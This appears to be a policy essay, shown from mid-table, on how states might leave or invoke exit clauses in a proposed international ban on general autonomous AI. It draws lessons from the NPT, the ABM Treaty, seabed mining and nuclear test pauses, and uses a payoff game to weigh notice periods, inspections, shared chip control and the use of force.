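| Declare the criteria met but stay in the treaty | Nothing, but others need not agree | Yes |
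| Withdraw under an exit clause | Usually that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | Until the notice period ends |
| Claim that others have already broken the ban | A serious breach | Yes, unless it lawfully suspends the treaty |
| Never join | Nothing | No, unless the ban becomes customary law |

A declaration by a state that stays in the treaty has no legal effect. It becomes dangerous if the government acts on it, for example by classifying a banned system as tool AI.

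### Judging one's own case

Japan left the whaling commission by giving notice, without having to prove anything. Arms control treaties often require a little more. A member may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The clause, quoted in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (Du Preez and Potter, 2003), also requires three months' notice and a statement of the events. The departing state itself judges whether the events are serious enough.

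Drafters wrote such clauses for threats, such as an enemy's new weapon. A government that thought AI had become safe would have to argue that this change threatened its supreme interests, perhaps because the ban was now holding back its economy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the same wording but does not require a statement of the events. Drafters should restore that requirement so that other states can at least check the claim.

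The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the general rules for leaving a treaty. A member of a treaty with no exit clause may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Written exit criteria make this argument very weak, because drafters who describe the conditions for ending a ban have foreseen them. Finke thinks the rule might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty, so it could not secretly build a banned system and then cite it as the reason for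 leaving.

After a serious breach, one member may suspend a treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every member's position. A secret project to build general autonomous AI would probably be such a breach. The member must normally notify the others and wait three months, and if another member objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. The wait can be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which a government afraid of a rival's AI would surely claim.

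Accusations of cheating can end a treaty for both sides. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty either.

### Four months or twelve

Scher and colleagues' draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the state must let the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains exposed to "protective actions" such as sabotage and military strikes.

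Finke recommends four months' notice, which is fairly short (the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier survey), and would not make the departing state give up its chips. Finke imagines that a state outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and the quickest planned time for a gigawatt site is 12 months. A member that gave four months' notice as soon as construction began would be free to train by the time the outsider could start, whereas a 12-month notice period could make it eight months late.

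The calculation changes if the leader is the one leaving. Suppose the United States gave notice while its models were seven months ahead of China's, the gap that Finke assumes. China could give notice on the same day, so neither would get a legal head start. But the United States would keep its technical lead, and if China still needed a gigawatt site, it would have to wait another eight months after the ban stopped binding them. A 12-month notice period would let China finish the site before the ban stopped binding them. Longer notice therefore makes leaving less attractive to the leader, but gives members less protection against an outsider.

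In Scher and colleagues' draft, a departing state's surrender of its chips matters more than the length of its notice. At the efficiency they assume, a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours. But a government that leaves the agreement to build AI has little reason to surrender its chips first. The United States or China could also use its veto on the Executive Council to block any arrangement for taking them. The terms would restrain a middle-sized country much better than they would restrain the two countries most able to build the banned systems.

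### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of help with nuclear research. Inspectors later found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear programme, and in February 1993 they demanded access to two storage sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal the next month. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, it cited an American–South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' "lack of impartiality", and offered no inspections during the notice period.

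That June, just before the notice ran out, North Korea began direct talks with the United States and suspended its withdrawal. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its production of weapons-grade plutonium in return for fuel oil and two reactors. The notice period had given the two governments time to negotiate before the withdrawal took effect.

The agreement collapsed in 2002 amid reports of a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had already served nearly all its notice in 1993. Most governments thought it had to give another three months' notice. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reports that Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty when those three months ended.

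The UN Security Council discussed North Korea's withdrawal the day before the three months ended. China and Russia opposed strong action, and the members only "expressed their concern". The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). The sanctions did not end the programme.

No other state has left the NPT. Du Preez and Potter had expected Japan and South Korea to stay, partly because the United States protected them with its own nuclear weapons. A country whose rival abandoned an AI ban might have no comparable protection.

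### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States followed the rules when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented defences against terrorists and rogue states. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, notes that North Korea had broken its treaty before leaving, whereas the United States left because its planned missile defences would have broken the treaty. Ahlström finds neither country's stated reasons persuasive and thinks the duty to give reasons did not restrain either country.

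Russia called the American decision a mistake but did not try to prevent it. In May 2002 the two countries signed a new treaty on reducing nuclear warheads. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

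Ahlström concluded before North Korea's first nuclear test that neither country had suffered for leaving, but it was too early to judge either case. Rivals needed years to develop new missiles, whereas states that already had the chips could respond to a departure from an AI ban within months.

### Mining the seabed without joining

The United States has not joined the law of the sea convention, so it attends the International Seabed Authority as an observer without a vote. The authority has issued 31 active contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. Commercial mining is in effect banned until the authority's members agree on rules for it, and they again failed to do so in July 2026.

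On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to start licensing mining in international waters (S&P Global, 2025). The order built on an older American licensing law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days.

In July 2026, the authority's members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive right to regulate such mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). They also discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an opinion on activities outside the convention. But Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the authority's council extended an exploration contract held by another subsidiary of The Metals Company, because it found that the subsidiary had met all the renewal criteria. Governments stressed that the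 extension did not signal approval of the company's behaviour, which the authority is investigating. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting its regulator cancel the permits of any company that helps to build banned systems elsewhere.

These protests have not stopped the American programme. In the main mining zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, companies have sought or obtained American rights to an area about half as large as the one the authority has designated for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December.

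Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, though, and no other country is known to accept such applications on its own. This may be partly because a country loses fairly little by starting to mine five years late, since most of the minerals will still be there. With general autonomous AI, a country that started five years late might never catch up.

### Nuclear tests: restraint that depends on others

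The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally that had not joined the pause, began testing in 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, citing the French tests among its reasons, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. The United States resumed two weeks later.

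A country does not always resume a banned activity when the conditions for ending the ban are met. A 1992 American law banned US nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban under the law's wording, but the United States still did not test because it saw little to gain. Aguirre's proposed American pause on AI would also lapse if other countries did not comply, but the United States would probably be much more tempted to resume development.

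At the end of October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because other countries had testing programmes. He gave no evidence at the time that any of them had secretly set off a nuclear explosion. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. It was still unclear what Trump intended, but on 5 November Putin told his officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations.

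### Why others may follow

A simple game shows why a declaration might end the ban whether or not it is true. Suppose two leading states, A and B, both observe the ban, and A then declares the danger over. The table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the states do | If the danger remains | If the danger has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
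| A leaves and B stays | 5, 0 | 8, 2 |
| Both leave | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |

If A leaves, B does better by following whether or not A is right, since its payoff is 1 rather than 0 in one case and 6 rather than 2 in the other. B therefore has no need to check A's evidence before it leaves. Both states benefit if A was right, but if A was mistaken or lying, they end up racing while the danger remains. Unlike the countries that waited before letting the 737 MAX fly again, B cannot protect itself by waiting.

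Expecting B to follow also restrains A. If the danger remains, A can expect to gain by leaving only if it thinks B has less than a one-in-four chance of following in time. (At exactly one in four, the expected payoff from leaving is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, the same as for staying.) A government with a large lead may well think this, so its declarations deserve the most suspicion.

Scher and colleagues would dispute the payoff of 5, because they think a superintelligence would endanger its builder too. If A agreed with them, it would leave only once it believed the danger had gone. But B cannot observe what A believes, and A could be wrong.

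The end of the nuclear test pause in 1961 fits this game well. The NPT and the seabed rules stayed in force after one state defied them because other states had protection or could safely wait. An AI ban would probably be more like the test pause, since falling behind could do a state so much harm.

### Making a declaration easier to trust

The two states could jointly certify that the danger has ended, with scientists from both examining the same evidence. If the scientists found that it had, both states could leave the ban together and get a payoff of 6 each. But either state could block the finding for selfish reasons, and A might still prefer to leave alone and get 8. Joint certification therefore works best when neither state has a large lead.

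A treaty could also require the declaring state to show its evidence to inspectors its rivals choose. The notice period could start only when the inspectors get full access, so a state that refused inspections, as North Korea did, could never complete it. The state would lose some of its lead because the inspectors would learn some of its methods, but if those methods do make AI safer, everyone else would benefit from learning them.

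If members agreed on sanctions in advance, a state would gain less by leaving alone. In the example, a penalty worth more than 1 would keep A in the treaty while the danger remained, but it would have to be worth more than 2 to make A wait for a joint exit after the danger had gone. Automatic sanctions would avoid a dispute like the one in the Security Council in 2003, but many countries would hesitate to impose them on the United States or China because the sanctions would also hurt their own economies.

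Sharing control of the chips would do more, because B would no longer need to follow A. Scher and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.
- New chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences.
- Countries could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

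A shutdown switch would let one government disable much of the other's economy during a trade dispute or at the start of a war, because the same clusters would run the AI systems that the ban allows. B could also use the switch to keep the ban in force after the danger had gone. Licences that expire after several months might be safer, because other countries could not shut everything down at once. None of these methods would control chips that a state had hidden. Scher and colleagues left all three out of their draft.

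### A rival that cheats in secret

The best argument for an exit clause is that a state may have good reason to leave if its rival is secretly building banned AI. In the game, a state that stays while the other builds gets the worst payoff. Finke recommends an exit clause mainly because a state outside the treaty might catch up, and would leave the clause out if no such state existed.

But a second project does not remove the danger from the first. If each project had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 percent. Leaving the ban makes the world safer only if the second state is more careful and can use its AI to stop the first in time, and nearly every government would believe that it meets both conditions.

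A state that suspects a rival of violating the ban should have to request an inspection before it can leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft gives inspectors access within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council approves, and the United States and China could each use their veto there to block inspections of their own sites. Removing that veto would take away one of the best excuses for leaving. If inspectors confirmed the violation, the treaty could let the other members temporarily do some of the banned work under inspection, so they would not have to leave completely.

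### The danger of enforcing the ban by force

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member may use force as a last resort only if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence or is about to start. But the member itself decides whether the evidence is good enough, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. If the United States or China had attacked, it could presumably veto the Council's criticism. Letting a state decide alone whether it may use force is more dangerous than letting it decide alone whether it may leave.

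The draft also limits the use of force. An attack must be proportionate, and the attacker must state publicly when it will stop and may not occupy territory permanently. Members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. This promise does not bind states that never joined, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A state that has left might also refuse to honour the promise.

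Scher and colleagues argue that states would act against such a threat anyway, so clear rules could deter violations and prevent abuse. Their examples include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons. The strikes also left inspectors unable to verify Iran's uranium.

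Threats can also drive a state out of a treaty. North Korea cited the American policy of pre-emptive strikes as one reason for leaving the NPT. Its warning that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war probably helped to weaken the Security Council's response. Fear of an American attack was a convenient explanation for North Korea to give, but du Preez and Potter thought that it might really have wanted nuclear weapons to deter one. A government that expected strikes on its data centres might likewise hide them in military bases or try to finish its AI sooner.

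Even a well-founded attack could do more harm than good. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction and a strike would stop it half the time. The strike would reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points. If the strike had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and such a war were half as bad as extinction, its expected harm would equal its expected benefit. A treaty that lets members threaten force should therefore at least require them to share their evidence with the accused state and offer an inspection first, unless the delay would let the project succeed.
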